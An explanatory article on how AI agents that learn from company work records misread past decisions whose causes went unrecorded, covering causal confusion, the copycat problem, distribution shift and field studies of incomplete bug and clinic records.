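# How AI agents misread recorded decisions whose context was never written down

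## How an agent learns from past decisions, and what it needs to know

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out work by using other software. For example, it might read a support ticket, look up the customer's account, fill in a form and send a reply. A general-purpose model comes with no knowledge of how a particular company handles refunds or discounts. The company can supply that knowledge from the thousands of past staff decisions recorded in its systems.

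A work record is what those systems store about a piece of work: the fields of a form, notes, messages, changes of status, and the decision itself. Such records now have a market price. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google won the bankruptcy auction for this data in August 2026 and plans to use it to improve its AI models. A judge approved the sale in November. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the data include an estimated 100 million emails, and that Google agreed to remove identities and leave out employees' medical data and disciplinary records. The staff have good reason to want those protections, but if a supervisor refused a request because of something in a disciplinary file, the training data may include the refusal without the file.

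The file is then unrecorded context, meaning anything that influenced a decision but appears in no record that the learner (the model or program doing the learning) can read. Phone calls and old favours are more common examples.

### An invented example: 200 discount requests

In an invented example, a company receives 200 requests for a discount larger than its policy allows, 100 from large customers and 100 from small ones. One manager decides them all. She approves a request if the customer's account manager has phoned her to confirm that an outage hurt the customer, and refuses all others.

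| | Call took place: approved | No call: refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Small customers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All customers | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The record of each request contains the customer's size, the discount asked for and the decision. After each approval the manager also types in an exception code. The call does not appear in the record.

The manager gives the discount to customers with a call and refuses those without one, whatever their size. Once the call is known, size doesn't help predict the decision, so P(approved | call, size) = P(approved | call). But the call isn't in the record, and without it size is very informative, because 80% of the large customers got the discount and 20% of the small ones did. Size is therefore a proxy, a recorded feature that predicts a decision only because it is correlated with an unrecorded cause. The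 exception code fits the decisions even better, appearing on all 100 approvals and no refusals, but it cannot have influenced them because the manager typed it afterwards.

### Three ways to learn from a record

The most direct way is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took from the information recorded at the time. The idea goes back at least to 1964. Given pairs of situations and actions (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, training looks for a policy π, a rule that turns situations into actions, that minimises the total error Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. In the discount example, s is the customer's size and the discount asked for, a is "approve" or "refuse", and the formula has no term for the reason. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), separates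 methods that reproduce how an expert acts from methods that try to recover why, and behavioural cloning belongs to the first group.

Learning from past decisions can work well in business. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in live use at T-Tech. The software logged whole support sessions: the state of the operator's screen, the chat, the customer's profile, clicks and form edits, times and routing details. The team used these logs to train a fairly small language model to predict the operator's next action. Its predictions matched the operator's actions 65% of the time, compared with 33% for the best general-purpose model working from a prompt alone. Operators then accepted or corrected the model's proposals, and the team used this feedback to train a second model to estimate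 how likely a proposed action was to be right. In the last stage, the system acted alone when that estimate was high enough. It completed 45% of sessions without an operator and cut operators' active time per customer by 39%, with no significant change in how correctly customers' problems were resolved.

Most of that gain came from frequent, low-risk procedural steps. Borovkov and colleagues also note that operators rely on tacit knowledge as well as written business rules. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person shows in action but cannot fully put into words, unlike the content of an unrecorded phone call, which anybody could have written down. The test of the trained model measured whether its action matched the operator's, so an action it chose for the wrong reasons counted as correct whenever the operator had done the same thing.

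An agent can also look up past cases as precedents without changing its model. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for faults in telecom equipment. The system searches about 130,000 old tickets for the 80 most similar to the new one, has a language model re-rank them, and keeps up to five. For the best two, it adds the engineers' investigation notes, where these exist. It also reads the equipment's logs and the technical documentation, and must assign the root cause it finds in the logs to one of 53 categories drawn from the old tickets.

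Another language model compared the system's reports on 987 real tickets with the engineers' analyses. The reports scored 4.94 out of 5 for clarity and 2.63 for accuracy. About 12% gave the exact or nearly exact root cause. Another 48% identified the right symptom and the right area of the equipment but gave a different mechanism than the engineers found.

ASTRA can check a precedent against logs, but an agent that looks up old discount requests can only compare records with each other, so it can't account for anything they leave out. For a new request from a large customer, it would find similar discount requests from other large customers, and on average four out of five of those would have been approved.

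The remaining way is for a language model or a person to read many past decisions and write down, as rules, the policy they seem to follow. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trace2Policy* at the logistics company SF Express, where auditors decide appeals about liability for damaged parcels. A language model extracted 62 rules from 476 usable decision records, which came from recordings of two expert auditors at work. The first version of the rules did not help. Five language models agreed with the auditors on 69.2% of decisions with the rules and 70.3% without them.

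Eight rounds of finding errors and patching the rules raised the average to 78.9%, but this was on the same cases that had guided the patches. On 139 new cases, one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 77.2% with the patched rules and 82.7% with no rules, although the rules did help it put cases into the right category. So rules that are drawn from real decisions and that experts would recognise can still make a capable model worse at the decision itself.

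*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared store of rules for all of a company's agents. Each entry states when the rule applies, what to do, and the rule's purpose, and entries may come from policy documents or from the way staff handled past exceptions. Policy documents often state a purpose, but someone writing an entry from a run of approved discounts has to supply one. "Large customers get more leeway because they bring in more revenue" would look reasonable to anyone who had only the 200 records. Kirchdorfer and colleagues want people to approve changes to the store, which would catch the mistake if the approver happens to know about the calls.

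### When the old pattern stops holding

A wrong reason may do little damage for a long time. If account managers keep phoning about most large customers and few small ones, an agent that goes by size will agree with the manager in most cases. The problem appears under distribution shift, when the situations the agent meets in use differ from those in the training records. Suppose the next outage hits a region where nearly all the customers are small. Account managers phone the manager about small customers all week, and she approves those customers' requests, but the agent refuses them.

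The agent can also cause a shift itself. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that in work with many steps, each action affects the situations that follow. A small early error can put the agent in a situation that the people in the records never faced, where it is more likely to err again.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, connect this problem with causes. As long as new cases resemble the training cases, a feature that merely accompanies the true cause goes on accompanying it, and a learner can rely on either. Under distribution shift the two may come apart, and only the true cause remains a safe guide to what the expert would do.

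### Observing and intervening

A diagram with three points makes this more precise. The top point is confirmed harm, meaning that an outage hurt the customer and the account manager phoned to confirm it. The lower left point is the manager's decision, and the lower right point is an outcome the company cares about, such as whether the customer renews its contract. An arrow runs from confirmed harm to the decision because the manager acts on what the call confirmed. Another runs from confirmed harm to renewal because a customer who has suffered an outage is more likely to leave. The last arrow runs from the decision to renewal because a discount may persuade the customer to stay.

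Confirmed harm is a confounder here, a factor that influences both the action and something else of interest. Since the record lacks it, it is an unobserved confounder. An analyst who compares renewals among approved and refused customers is comparing customers with confirmed harm to customers without it. She might well conclude that discounts drive customers away, even if every discount made the customer who got it more likely to stay. (Confounders can also be visible. In the driving and game-playing tasks that de Haan and colleagues study, the confounder is the previous situation together with the previous action.)

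Observing a variable means reading the value it already has, while intervening, written do(x), means setting its value from outside. On the diagram, an intervention deletes every arrow into the variable and leaves the others alone. Of the 200 requests, all 100 that were approved followed a phone call, so P(call | approved) = 1. Suppose someone instead picks one of the 200 at random and approves it without asking the manager. This deletes the arrow from confirmed harm to the decision. Approving a discount cannot cause an earlier call, so the chance that a call took place is still 100 out of 200, and P(call | do(approved)) = 0.5.

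The same operation applies to what the learner reads. If someone changed "large" to "small" on the form and the call still took place, the manager would decide as before, but she would refuse if someone prevented the call. De Haan and colleagues treat distribution shift as an intervention on the learner's inputs. They prove, under mild assumptions, that correctly predicting how the expert would respond to such interventions requires the correct causal diagram. A good predictor is enough for an agent that only has to reproduce last year's decisions on last year's mix of requests. To decide as the manager would when conditions change, the agent needs to know about the call, and whether it can find out depends on where the call left a trace.

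### Where the cause of a decision can be

If the form had a yes/no field for the call, the record would contain the cause, but the learner could still miss it because the exception code also fits the 200 decisions perfectly. This is called causal confusion. The learner has the true cause among its inputs but relies on something correlated with it, like a driving model that brakes when the dashboard brake light is on.

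SF Express had a problem similar to the one with the exception code. Its audit system showed a parcel's current liability code, which the reviewer might already have changed during the review whose result the rules were meant to predict. In one round of patching, accuracy on a small set of test cases fell from 90% to 70%. It recovered once the rules ignored the current code and relied on the words reviewers used to describe their action.

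The call may also have left a trace in another system, such as the phone log or an email from the account manager. Recoverable context is context that is missing from the record of the decision but stated in or implied by another record. Kirchdorfer and colleagues give the example of an invoice that does not match its purchase order. One document allows price differences below 250 euros for preferred suppliers. A procurement policy requires compliance review for every difference on medical equipment, whatever the amount, and a help article explains who is responsible at one subsidiary. An agent that has read only one of these documents can confidently give a wrong answer.

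The cause may also be recorded nowhere. For example, the account manager phoned the manager, who said yes, and neither wrote anything down. More searching will not help, and the agent should recognise that it lacks the reason. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about a workplace's chats, emails, reports and slides, tests this ability as well as the ability to settle conflicts between sources. Some of its questions cannot be answered from the available evidence, and the agent should recognise this.

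The record of the decision looks the same whether the call is in the phone log or in no system at all. ASTRA had a similar limitation with hardware faults, where 68% of its reports scored 2 or less out of 5 for accuracy. Javaji and colleagues attribute this to the system's lack of access to circuit board measurements needed for a diagnosis. Whether such measurements are in a database the agent can't access or were never taken makes no difference to the agent, but it matters to the company because an engineer can connect an existing database, while missing measurements require someone to start taking them.

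## What work records leave out

The manager's phone call would have been easy to record. Other influences on a decision are harder to write down, and some never come up in conversation. In two field studies, one in an accounting office and one at Microsoft, researchers found real examples by taping or interviewing the people who did the work.

### Kinds of unrecorded context

The most familiar omission is a fact that someone heard in conversation. For *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) taped a clerk and her supervisor working out whether to pay an overdue invoice. All eight items on the order had arrived, but the files showed payment for only two. The overdue invoice covered two more, which left four items with no sign of a bill. The clerk remembered someone at the supplier telling her that a number on the invoice marked it as the third for that order. The office already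 had two others, so probably no bill was missing. She rechecked the documents and noticed that one of the earlier invoices was only page 2, and that the tax on it was too high for the goods it listed. The other four items must have been on page 1, and the office had already paid for them. The number was written on the overdue invoice, but the clerk knew what it meant only from the conversation.

Work records also leave out relationships and favours. Once they had solved the puzzle, the supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and offer to pay the overdue invoice in exchange for the missing page. Someone who read the folder later would find a payment and an invoice page, with nothing to connect the two.

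Work records also leave out constraints that nobody states because everyone involved already knows them, such as a tight budget, a release date or a quarrel between departments. In *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009), Aranda and Venolia traced the histories of ten software bugs at Microsoft. A user trying an early version of a product had reported one of them, an installation problem, and the team closed it within two days without fixing it. At the time, the team was meeting in person every day to decide which bugs deserved attention, and most bugs got a minute or less. The bug's record included the decision, but the researchers learned from people how rushed the team had been.

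Informal authority is influence over a decision that doesn't come from a person's official role. Microsoft's bug records list an owner for each bug, but in four of the ten cases, people listed as owners had done nothing to resolve the bug or had no stake in it. An agent that used the owner field to decide whom to consult would sometimes ask someone who wasn't involved.

Finally, a form may require a reason but offer only a fixed menu of them. When Microsoft staff close a bug, they choose a resolution such as "Fixed", "Won't Fix" or "By Design", which means that the software is behaving as intended. One of the ten bugs carried the label "Won't Fix" when the right choice was "By Design". A model trained on that record would learn that the team leaves this sort of fault unrepaired, although the team didn't consider it a fault. A menu can also lack the right answer. In the discount example, a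 form that offered only "large customer" and "competitor's price" as reasons would force the manager to pick a false one.

### Ten bugs at Microsoft

Aranda and Venolia asked whether a bug's electronic record adequately described what people had done about it. They picked nine bugs at random from three product divisions, all closed within the previous two weeks so that people would still remember them. At their request, a customer support engineer supplied a tenth that had come in as a customer complaint. For each bug, they started with the last people to touch the record and worked backwards, interviewing those involved and collecting every email or document the interviewees mentioned. They interviewed 26 people in all.

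They also kept four versions of each history. The first used only what software could extract from the bug's record. The second added what software could extract from emails and other databases. For the third, a person read all of this material and worked out connections that the software had missed. The fourth added the interviews. The table totals the events, such as messages or status changes, that Aranda and Venolia counted in each version. It lists C10, the customer complaint, separately from the bugs they chose at random.

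| Evidence used | C10 | Nine random bugs | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug record, automated | 17 | 86 | 103 |
| Plus emails and other databases, automated | 78 | 237 | 315 |
| Plus a person's reading of the evidence | 149 | 370 | 519 |
| Plus interviews | 220 | 397 | 617 |

C10 has the largest gap, with 17 events in the automated history and 220 in the full one, but it is also the only bug the researchers didn't choose at random. In the other nine, the bug record alone yielded 22% of the events, and all the electronic evidence together yielded 93%. Most of the events missing from the bug records could therefore be recovered from other electronic evidence, although a single security bug accounts for nearly all of the gain from having a person read the evidence.

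The count of events overstates the quality of the electronic evidence. The bug records were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all ten. Even with every email, meeting request and specification the researchers could find, the history lacked important details in nine cases. In one, a developer added hundreds of lines of code shortly after someone found the bug. He had copied them from the code of his old company, which Microsoft had bought, but the timestamps alone would suggest that he had written them very quickly. In another, the team had resolved the bug before anyone created a record for it.

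A careful reader could also infer too much from the records. For the bug wrongly labeled "Won't Fix", the evidence first suggested to the researchers that 15 people had been involved, but after the interviews they put the number at 9.

Questions that began with "why" were probably the hardest to answer from the records. Why did a tester file a bug that she suspected was a false alarm? Why did weeks of silence follow a burst of frantic emails? Why did the group that reviewed the installation problem decide against fixing it? The daily meetings and the minute per bug go some way towards answering the last question, and they are the sort of thing a model can't learn from a field that reads "By Design". Aranda and Venolia found that the answers, which came out in interviews, would often explain the whole course of events. (Interviews can also serve to test whether an agent has learned the right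 reasons.)

The researchers then sent a survey to 1,500 randomly chosen Microsoft employees, divided equally between developers, testers and program managers. They received 110 responses. Each person answered questions about the last bug that he or she had played a main part in resolving, after rereading its record and any emails about it. The results show which parts of a record are least reliable:

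- The resolution was inaccurate for 10% of bugs.
- The root cause was incomplete, inaccurate or missing for 26%.
- The account of what people did to correct the bug was incomplete, inaccurate or missing for 35%.
- The named owner was driving the work in only 34% of cases, and in 11% had nothing to do with the bug.
- In 10% of cases, the main people who worked on the bug did not appear in the record at all.

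According to the first three figures, the recorded outcome of a case was usually right, but the explanation was wrong or missing much more often. A model that predicts outcomes can therefore train on fairly good data and score well, while a model that has to explain them has worse data to work from.

All the study's evidence comes from one company, and ten bugs are too few to estimate how common any particular error is. With a response rate of 7.3%, the people who answered the survey may not be typical. They may also have underestimated how many people were involved, since no respondent reported more than 15 people working directly on a bug, while three of the ten traced bugs had more than that. The study also predates the searchable team chat that many companies now use. Aranda and Venolia tried the method on the development of one new feature but left it out because it differed so much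 from bug fixing, so the percentages may not apply to other work such as refunds or discounts.

### What later studies found

No one appears to have repeated the whole study at another company, with interviews about each case. Several later studies test parts of it.

Microsoft's tools may have caused the gaps by making it too easy to skip a field, but a stricter system at IBM also produced biased records. Developers on IBM's Jazz team had to name the issue that each code change was meant to fix. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan, in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010), examined 13,367 fixed issues from this team and found that 82% had a link to code. Some of the others may not have needed one, since 30% of the bugs in the Microsoft survey involved no change to the code. But the developers behind the linked issues had more experience, on the whole, than the developers behind fixed issues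 in general. A model trained only on the linked issues would learn too much from experienced developers and too little from everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues think the bias probably comes from how software teams work, because it persisted even with strict tools.

Aranda and Venolia suggested that open-source projects might have fewer gaps, since their members do most of their communicating online. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) reports a global survey of developers that found roughly half of open-source activity is invisible. Work can go unnoticed and still leave a record somewhere, so this figure isn't an estimate of missing records. But it gives little reason to think that working online solves the problem.

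The old complaints about bug records persist. Torun et al. (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era*, write that bug reports are often vague or incomplete and that developers often fail to link their code to the issue it is meant to solve. Montgomery, Lüders and colleagues (2026), in *Smells Depend on the Context*, interviewed 26 people at 19 companies about 31 questionable habits in the use of issue trackers, the systems that hold bug reports and other tasks. Examples include leaving the priority field blank and writing in a comment that a ticket is closed but not changing its status. The interviewees said that many of the 31 never occurred where they worked or did no harm, depending on factors such as team size and the stage of the work.

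A small team can leave a ticket's priority blank because everybody knows what is urgent. At another company, a blank priority may mean that nobody has looked at the ticket yet. A model trained on both companies' tickets cannot tell from that field alone which meaning applies.

In a review of Aranda and Venolia's paper, the software writer Greg Wilson (2021) says that many studies based on mining records do not address what their data failed to capture. He says this is the first thing he checks when he reviews such studies.

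### Why careful people keep incomplete records

Sociologists who studied record-keeping decades ago found better explanations than carelessness for the gaps in records. In *“Good” organizational reasons for “bad” clinic records*, Garfinkel (1967) describes an attempt to use the files of a psychiatric clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, to learn how its staff chose which applicants to treat. This is much the same problem as learning a company's discount policy from its past decisions.

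The researchers could read the patient's sex directly from the file in nearly all of the 661 cases they reviewed, and the age in 91%. Information about the choice was less complete. Staff discussed whether to accept an applicant at an intake meeting, but the meeting's decision was missing in 8% of cases and the name of the person in charge of it in 50%. The applicant's motivation for therapy, which might well have influenced the decision, was missing in 32%, and the researchers had to infer it in another 40%.

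Garfinkel gives several reasons why sensible staff would produce such files. A clinician can note a patient's age and sex at a glance, but taking a full employment history uses time that the clinic could spend on treatment. Staff also find it hard to stay motivated when they have to collect information for future uses that nobody can specify yet.

A clinician filling in a form may find that both "yes" and "no" would give a false impression of a case he knows well. He could add a note in the margin, but this happens with too many questions and patients for him to do so every time. If he tries to help by following the instructions and ticking a box, he distorts the case. The meaning of the boxes can also change when the clinic changes its procedures, even if the wording on the form stays the same. A model trained on several years of forms would treat the old and new answers as equivalent.

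Recording the real reason for a decision can also harm a person's career or the organization. A manager who approves a discount as a favour to a colleague has a reason to leave the favour out of the record.

Garfinkel considers the objection that a stricter clinic director might fix some of this. He answers that the files have another purpose, which takes priority over research. Staff keep them in case someone later asks whether the clinic treated a patient properly. He contrasts them with a record of instalment payments, which anyone who knows the rules can read correctly. To understand a clinic file, a reader needs to know the people in it, the people who wrote it and how the clinic worked. Staff can use that knowledge to fill in what the file omits, but a model trained on the files lacks it. The figures on missing information are straightforward evidence. The claim about the files' main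 purpose is an interpretation and harder to test, but it explains why staff would diligently keep files that seemed so poor to the researchers.

The accounting office that Suchman studied is a good place to look for an exception, because its files had to make sense to outside auditors. Its official procedure was to collect the purchase order, delivery record and invoice, check them against each other, and then pay. In one case, involving an overdue invoice, the purchase order and a page of an earlier invoice were missing. Once the clerk and her supervisor had worked out what had happened, the office paid as though the record were complete and filled in the missing documents where necessary.

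Suchman doesn't regard this as faking. Staff had to make sure that the office paid what it owed and that the file showed why, so putting the file in order was part of the job. But the finished folder looks as if the work had followed the official steps. A model trained on such folders would learn that payment comes after the last document arrives, and an agent built on it might hold up a payment that the office would have made. Suchman analyses a single episode and presents the study as preliminary, so it shows that a complete record can also mislead a learner, but not how often this happens.

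Hospital records also leave out useful information. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* found that nurses keep some records for administration and others for their own clinical work. Nurses find the clinical records more useful, but most of these never enter the patient's medical record.

Berg and Goorman (1999), in *The contextual nature of medical information*, propose a "law of medical information", which holds that the further information has to travel from the setting where it was produced, the more work it takes to separate it from that setting. A note that a nurse writes for a colleague on the same ward needs little explanation, but it needs much more if a researcher in another country is to use it. *Three controversies in health data science* illustrates why with a study in which American doctors updated their lists of patients' current problems at anywhere from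 5% to 60% of visits, depending on the doctor. A reader can therefore infer quite a lot from a condition's absence from one doctor's list, but almost nothing from its absence from another's.

Training an agent on a company's records separates the information from the setting in which people produced it. A new employee reading the same records can at least ask a coworker what an entry means.

### Chat logs and recorded calls

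Many companies now keep years of chat messages and record their calls and meetings, so someone could object that the gap the older studies describe has since closed.

The Microsoft figures partly support this. In 2008, when people still settled a lot in corridors and on the phone, 93% of the events in the nine random bugs left an electronic trace, and the share may well be higher today. The automated methods of the time also missed connections that a person could find. Aranda and Venolia imagine a note saying that a fix will not address another group's concerns and that someone will file a separate bug. A person could guess that the two groups had talked, look up the other group's members, search their emails and find the second bug. A language model with access to the same systems can now do much of this work.

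Software can listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* (2026) predicts that this will improve the quality of health records, but it also describes a problem that better notes won't remove. Suppose one hospital treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, more aggressively than another. Models trained on each hospital's records will learn different patterns, even if every entry is accurate. The hospital's policy influences each treatment, but the doctors have no reason to mention it each time.

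Recording more also doesn't guarantee that the useful part is easy to find. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* (2015) found that clinicians in a highly computerized health system still couldn't easily retrieve helpful context about their patients. The important details were often specific to one patient's situation, so standard fields didn't capture them well. Language models are better at searching free text than the tools those clinicians had, but they still need permission to read it. Privacy rules can keep a relevant file out of the training data, as with the disciplinary records in the Spirit Airlines sale.

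People can also discuss work outside the issue tracker. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), a collection of good practices, treats a closed bug with no comments as a warning sign, but makes an exception for organizations that discuss bugs in chat or face to face. An agent may be able to find a discussion that took place in chat, but one held face to face may have left no record.

Recording may itself lead people to leave things out. Montgomery and colleagues had two interviewers take notes instead of recording their interviews, because they wanted people to speak openly about their companies' practices. If researchers expect a recording to make people guarded about how they use an issue tracker, managers will probably be more guarded about favours and office politics. This is an inference, and how often people at work avoid recorded channels for this reason is an open question. Such guardedness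 is also a problem for proposals to record reasons as work happens, because giving a reason is riskiest for people whose reasons are sensitive.

Nobody seems to have repeated Aranda and Venolia's count of events at a company that keeps its chats and records its meetings, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. It has probably shrunk most for facts that people say aloud or type. The phone call about the outage would be in a call archive, where an agent with access could find it. A recording of the meeting about the installation bug would help less, because it would contain about a minute of talk among people who all knew why they were in a hurry and had no reason to explain it.

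## Causal confusion: the cause is recorded but the learner relies on something else

An agent could learn the wrong reason even if the records were complete. Suppose the discount form has a yes/no field for the phone call, and staff always fill it in correctly. A model could still rely on the exception code, which fits the 200 past decisions just as well.

### What causal confusion is

De Haan and colleagues define the problem for an expert who acts repeatedly, such as a driver. At each moment the learner sees a set of inputs and the expert's action. The inputs that influence the action are its causes. The rest are nuisance variables, which may be correlated with the action but don't influence it. Every cause is among the inputs, but the learner doesn't know which ones they are. Causal confusion, or causal misidentification, occurs when a model that copies the expert gets the causes wrong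 and fails in use as a result.

To illustrate this, they imagine two driving models trained on the same video of a person driving. Model A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B sees the same video with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on recorded video, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. That rule worked while a person was driving, since the driver saw a pedestrian and braked, which turned on the light. Once A is driving, it brakes only when the light is on, which requires A to be braking already.

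The usual way to check a model is to test it on recordings held back from training. This can't reveal A's fault. The same person drove the same car in those recordings, so the light accompanies braking there too. Held-back data can expose a model that has memorised its training examples, but A has found a pattern that holds in every recording. A more useful warning sign is that a model performs worse in use when it has more information.

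### Experiments with the previous action

De Haan and colleagues looked for this sign in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs already trained to do the tasks. For each task, two models of the same design learned from the same demonstrations. One received only the ordinary inputs, and the other also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen.

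Models that saw the previous action and models that didn't both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When the models took control, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the model that saw the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

The researchers had deliberately added the misleading input to these tasks. For a more natural case, they cite Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained two models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One model received an overhead view of the road, and the other also received the car's recent path.

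| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with history had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted the recorded actions better, but it crashed almost twice as often. The collision counts varied a lot (the spread was 5.72 with history and 2.55 without), and Wang and colleagues did not test what the model with history relied on. De Haan and colleagues still regard the table as strong evidence of causal confusion. The table does show the same combination of better prediction and worse control as the Pong experiment, where the misleading input was known.

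### The exception code

The exception code would cause the same trouble in an office. Suppose 200 new discount requests arrive, with the same mix of customers and phone calls as before. The manager types the code only after she approves a request, so the field is empty on every new request.

| What the model relies on | Correct on 200 past requests | Correct on 200 live requests |
|---|---|---|
| Exception code | 200 | 100 |
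| Customer size | 160 | 160 |
| Phone call field | 200 | 200 |

The model that relies on the code rejects all 200 live requests and is right about the 100 that the manager would refuse. The model that relies on size approves the 100 large customers and refuses the 100 small ones, and is right about 80 in each group. If the company chose between the two models by their accuracy on past requests, it would choose the one that relies on the code, even though that model gets 60 fewer live requests right.

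People would soon notice an agent that rejected everything. The fault would be harder to spot if account managers sometimes entered the code themselves while on the phone. Suppose they had done so for 60 of the 100 live requests that the manager would approve. The code model would then be right on 160 requests, the same as the size model, but all 40 of its mistakes would be refusals of customers the outage had hurt.

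The liability code at SF Express, which reviewers could change mid-review, was a real example of such a field. Checking when staff filled in each field can catch such cases.

### Why more of the same records would not help

More records may not reveal which input matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple linear model to show why. Let X be a table with one row per recorded case and one column per input, and let W hold the weight the expert gives each input, so that her actions are XW. If two inputs always move together in the records, there is some non-zero V for which XV = 0. Then X(W + V) = XW, so the wrong weights W + V fit every record as well as the right ones.

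In the discount example, let c be 1 if the call took place and k be 1 if the exception code is present. The manager's rule is to approve when c = 1. But c and k are equal in all 200 records, so the formula w·c + (1 − w)·k gives the right answer for any value of w. On a live request k is 0, and the formula reduces to w·c. The model then scores a customer with a call correctly only if w = 1, but every other value of w fits the records equally well. A few approvals without a code would be enough to determine w, while another 10,000 requests of the same kind would not.

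Statistical tests for causes can also fail. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each input revealed about the expert's action. The two true causes scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance variable scored 0.654, so it looked more important than one of the causes. A standard further test measures how much an input helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. On this test all three scores fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs was a cause. The scores fell because the car's present state follows exactly from its previous state and action, so it adds no information once those are known, even though the expert responds to it.

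### Searching for the right causes

De Haan and colleagues therefore collect new evidence. Each input may or may not be a cause, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ candidate diagrams. A discount form with four inputs (size, discount asked for, call and code) has 16, and a form with 30 inputs has more than a billion. Their method works as follows:

1. Write each candidate as a list G of n ones and zeros, with a one for every input that it treats as a cause.
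2. Train a single network f on all the candidates. For each training example, draw a random G, set the inputs marked zero to zero, and give the network both the remaining inputs and G itself. Training minimises the average of ℓ(f(X⊙G, G), A), where ⊙ means multiplying item by item. The finished network can act as any of the 2ⁿ policies, depending on the G it receives.
3. Choose among the candidates with expert queries or trial runs. For expert queries, let a mixture of the policies act, pick the situations where they disagree most, and ask the expert what to do in those. For trial runs, let one policy at a time carry out the whole task and record its total reward.
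4. Use these results to estimate how much each input helps or harms, which avoids having to test every candidate separately. Return the candidate that now looks most likely.

On all 200 old discount requests, the policy that uses the call and the policy that uses the code make the same decisions, so those records can't distinguish them. The policies disagree on a live request where the call took place but the code is blank. If someone shows the manager that request, she approves it, and her approval is evidence against the policy that uses the code.

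In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes. After tens of runs, the chosen policies performed nearly as well as models that had never been given the previous action. Expert queries also helped. DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks an expert to label the situations the learner reaches, needed far more queries to achieve similar rewards, with hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

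The Atari games were harder because a single pixel isn't a meaningful candidate for a cause. Another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally each representing one thing, such as the ball's position. Trial runs then improved play in all three games, but expert queries didn't work. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for playing well.

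Both ways of choosing would be difficult for a company, because trial runs would let policies that may be badly wrong decide real customers' requests, and expert queries take up the manager's time. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a method that needs neither. It sets the starting situation at random and checks which inputs and which expert actions vary with it. If nothing in the starting situation is linked both to an input and to the actions that soon follow, the method hides that input from the learner. They prove that, under their assumptions, this never hides a true cause. The method suits a simulated pole-balancing task, where an experimenter can start the pole at any angle, better than a discount desk, where someone would have to create artificial customers.

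### The copycat problem

The misleading input is very often the expert's own previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes until it turns green, then accelerates. A model that repeats the driver's last action is right at every moment except when the light changes, but if it controlled the car, it would keep repeating its own braking and never drive off.

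They argue that the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can work out past actions from its inputs. Case files can easily meet both conditions. Suppose staff review a complaint every day, choose "wait" for 19 days and escalate it on the 20th. An agent that copies the previous day's choice is right on 18 of the 19 days after the first, but it never escalates anything.

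To test the idea, Wen and colleagues trained models on six simulated robots, showing them only the two latest observations of the robot's joints. They measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the models' actions were more predictable than the expert's. A walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some models trained to make a robot run never started moving it. But seeing the earlier observation improved performance in five of the six tasks, because a single observation doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. So a model can have the copycat problem even when the extra information improves its overall performance.

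Their remedy trains two networks against each other. The first summarises the recent observations and predicts the next action from the summary. The second predicts the previous action from the same summary, and training rewards the first network for making this difficult. Some of the summary's information about the previous action is also needed to predict the next one, so the second network is also given the correct next action. Training then doesn't reward the first network for leaving out information that both actions share.

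The full method raised the walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. On the humanoid robot it reached only 671, against the expert's 4,963. Held-back tests were an especially poor guide to the performance of the version without an extra filter on the summary. On Hopper, its prediction error was about ten times that of ordinary behavioural cloning, but it earned more than twice the reward.

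Two earlier remedies did poorly in the same tests. The method of de Haan and colleagues scored below ordinary cloning on all four robots where it could run, apparently because it couldn't separate the inputs into meaningful parts. The other, which *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes for driving, hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples. A version of it did worse than ordinary cloning on five of the six robots. Wen and colleagues' own remedy did not significantly improve results when the inputs were images.

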